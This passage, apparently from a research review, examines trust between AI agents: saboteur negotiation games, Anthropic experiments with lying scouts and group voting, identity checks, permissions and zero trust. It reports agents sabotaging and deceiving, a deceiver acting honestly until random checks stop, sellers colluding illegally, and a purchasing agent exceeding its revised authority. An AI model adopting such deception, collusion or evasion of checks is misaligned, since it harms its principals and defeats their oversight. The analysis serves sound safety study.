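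Yet agents that saw only these scores did not reach significantly more deals than agents without scores. In a second setting, Grok agents with scores reached a deal in 35.5% of games, and in 66% when the researchers added advice on how to use the scores. The advice made little difference to Gemini. Every game had a deal that all four honest agents could have accepted and that didn't need the saboteur's vote. Some honest agents rejected good offers from partners they trusted because they hoped for better ones, or because they expected the saboteur's vote to block the deal anyway.

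The scores were also better for ranking partners than for deciding whether to take a risk. In the main setting, the saboteur's average score was 0.42–0.51 and the honest agents' average was 0.75–0.80. An agent that treated these scores as probabilities of cooperation would have accepted the saboteur at a threshold of 0.3 and rejected everyone at a threshold of 0.88.

### One liar and one witness

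Anthropic tested two opposite errors, trusting too much and trusting too little, in experiments it published in August 2026. In one experiment, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted what honest scouts said. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

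In the other experiment, four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but combining them with the facts only individual agents knew showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups based on the other models did so in 17–36%. Four agents voting at random would do so 31% of the time. The choice itself was easy, since a single agent with all the facts got it right nearly every time.

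Suspicion helps with the scouts because it leads the listener to compare their reports. Suppose two scouts report that traffic on a road moves at 60 km/h, a third scout lies and reports 20, and the alternative road is known to allow 50. A listener that averages the three reports gets 47 and takes the alternative, which is slower. A listener that suspects a lie can notice that one scout contradicts the other two and ignore its report.

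In the group, nobody else can confirm the decisive fact, so requiring agreement would again mean rejecting it. Suppose the shared facts make option A 80% likely to be better, and one member then reports a fact that proves B is better. An honest member would report this only if it were true, while a liar would report it either way. If the others think there is a 5% chance that the member is lying, B becomes 83% likely to be better. At 30%, B is only 45% likely, so they stay with A. They should switch only if the chance of lying is below 25%. When one scout in four is a liar, it is reasonable to give any scout a 25% chance of lying, but the same suspicion in the group would be just enough to make the others ignore the member's report.

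Anthropic concludes that making a model more or less suspicious fixes one problem but worsens the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both, so a model can improve at both by becoming more selective. Distrust may also explain only part of the groups' failure, since a member may never have mentioned its fact or may have given up once the others agreed. Counting how often members stated the decisive fact would separate these explanations.

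General suspicion can also lead an agent to see evidence that isn't there. In AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, an experiment with hidden saboteurs, technical problems made GPT-5 unusually quiet. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and then "found" a secret pattern in the blank spaces of a script it had written.

### What can replace judgement of character

An agent doesn't always have to decide whether its partner is honest. Four common measures reduce how much depends on that judgement.

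| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Whose agent this is | Whether it will cooperate |
| Signed message | Who sent it and that nobody altered it | Whether it is true |
| Independent check | Whether one claim or piece of work is sound | What the partner will do next |
| Limited permissions | The most that a betrayal can cost | Whether a betrayal will happen |

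Verified identity makes it harder for one agent to build a reputation by using several accounts that vouch for one another (a Sybil attack). Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Owning many agents isn't fraud in itself, but a reputation system is easy to cheat if it treats each agent's endorsement as independent.

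Independent checks can greatly reduce the trust an agent needs. Suppose an agent can give up 2 points to learn reliably whether its partner will cooperate in the hunt with 50 points at stake. Checking, then hunting stag with cooperators and hare otherwise, is the best policy when the estimate of trust is between 0.29 and 0.96. Below that range the agent should hunt hare without checking, and above it the check is worth less than 2 points. But the estimate passes 0.96 after 25 honest acts, so a deceiver can act honestly until the checks stop. Continuing to check at random would make this less rewarding.

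Language models do not seem to choose their checks this carefully. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) compares their decisions with those that would minimise expected cost. The models often bought too much protection or paid for tests with no expected value. They also failed to use free evidence from ordinary cooperation.

Limited permissions reduce the loss from betrayal. If they cap it at 4 points, the threshold falls to 0.5, and an agent can hunt with a stranger. However, a partner with fewer permissions may also be less useful. If the limits cut the value of a successful hunt from 10 to 6, the threshold goes back up to 0.7. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) proposes tying permissions to a trust score and letting the system revoke them. This would contain a partner that becomes unreliable, but a deceiver with a good record would presumably receive more permissions before it defected.

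### Zero trust between organisations

Reid and colleagues wrote their framework for the Australian government. It classifies meetings between agents by the rules the agents have in common.

| Where the agents meet | Rules in common | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | The organisation's own | It knows where each agent comes from |
| On a platform shared by several organisations | A joint agreement, with shared infrastructure | The agreement or platform vouches for members |
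| On the open internet | None, except standards that some adopt voluntarily | Verification, or no trust |

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents on the open internet assume any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it first appears. This approach, known as *zero trust*, means authenticating, authorising and verifying every request. They argue that an agent needs many interactions to judge a stranger's character, and that a hostile stranger can manipulate the evidence. They also cite an experiment in which one persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group of debating language models by 10 to 40 percentage points.

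An organisation can follow this advice by restricting its agent to a narrow task, such as recommending products from a catalogue, or by having a general agent deal mainly with partners that follow the same voluntary standards. Technical standards for digital identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for language models' tendency to pass on more praise than criticism.

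They acknowledge that a restricted agent is much less versatile. The other drawbacks can be roughly estimated with the stag hunt. The table covers the case where honest strangers always cooperate, hostile ones always betray, each betrayal subtracts 50 points, and a perfect check subtracts 2.

| Policy towards strangers | Average points if 5% are hostile | Average points if 20% are hostile |
|---|---|---|
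| Trust everyone | 7 | −2 |
| Refuse everyone | 3 | 3 |
| Check everyone | 7.65 | 6.6 |

Refusing all strangers gives up most of the gains from cooperation when few are hostile. Checking everyone does best in both cases, but only because the check takes few resources and is always right. An agent can test code before running it but can't test in advance whether a rival will keep a ceasefire. Without such a test, zero trust may amount to refusal, and two agents that both want a ceasefire could each reject it.

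### What remains unsettled for the principals

A good reputation among agents doesn't show that an agent serves its principal well. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game might have earned excellent reputations by keeping their illegal agreement. According to Anderson, there is currently no evidence that any agent in the Hugging Face attack tried to report or stop the others. If agents scored one another only on how well they cooperated, an agent that reported such an attack could get a lower score. To protect principals, a score would need evidence from them.

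That evidence may be hard for principals to collect. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that an agent has information its principal lacks, including its context and reasoning. A principal may therefore see that its agent trusted a stranger but not know why.

The agent and its principal may also face different thresholds. If a company rewards its agent for completed deals and doesn't penalise it for losses, the agent has reason to act as if the threshold were 0.3, even when the company stands to lose 50 points. Having the agents verify each other's identities would not correct this, because both could be exactly who they claim to be.

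Reid and colleagues give a related example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong, and the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest confirming the agent's authority again before the deal and adding a cooling-off period after it, which would slow honest deals too. They leave it to lawmakers and legal scholars to decide how existing law applies to agents, so it is unclear who should bear the loss when an agent makes every required check and still trusts a deceiver.
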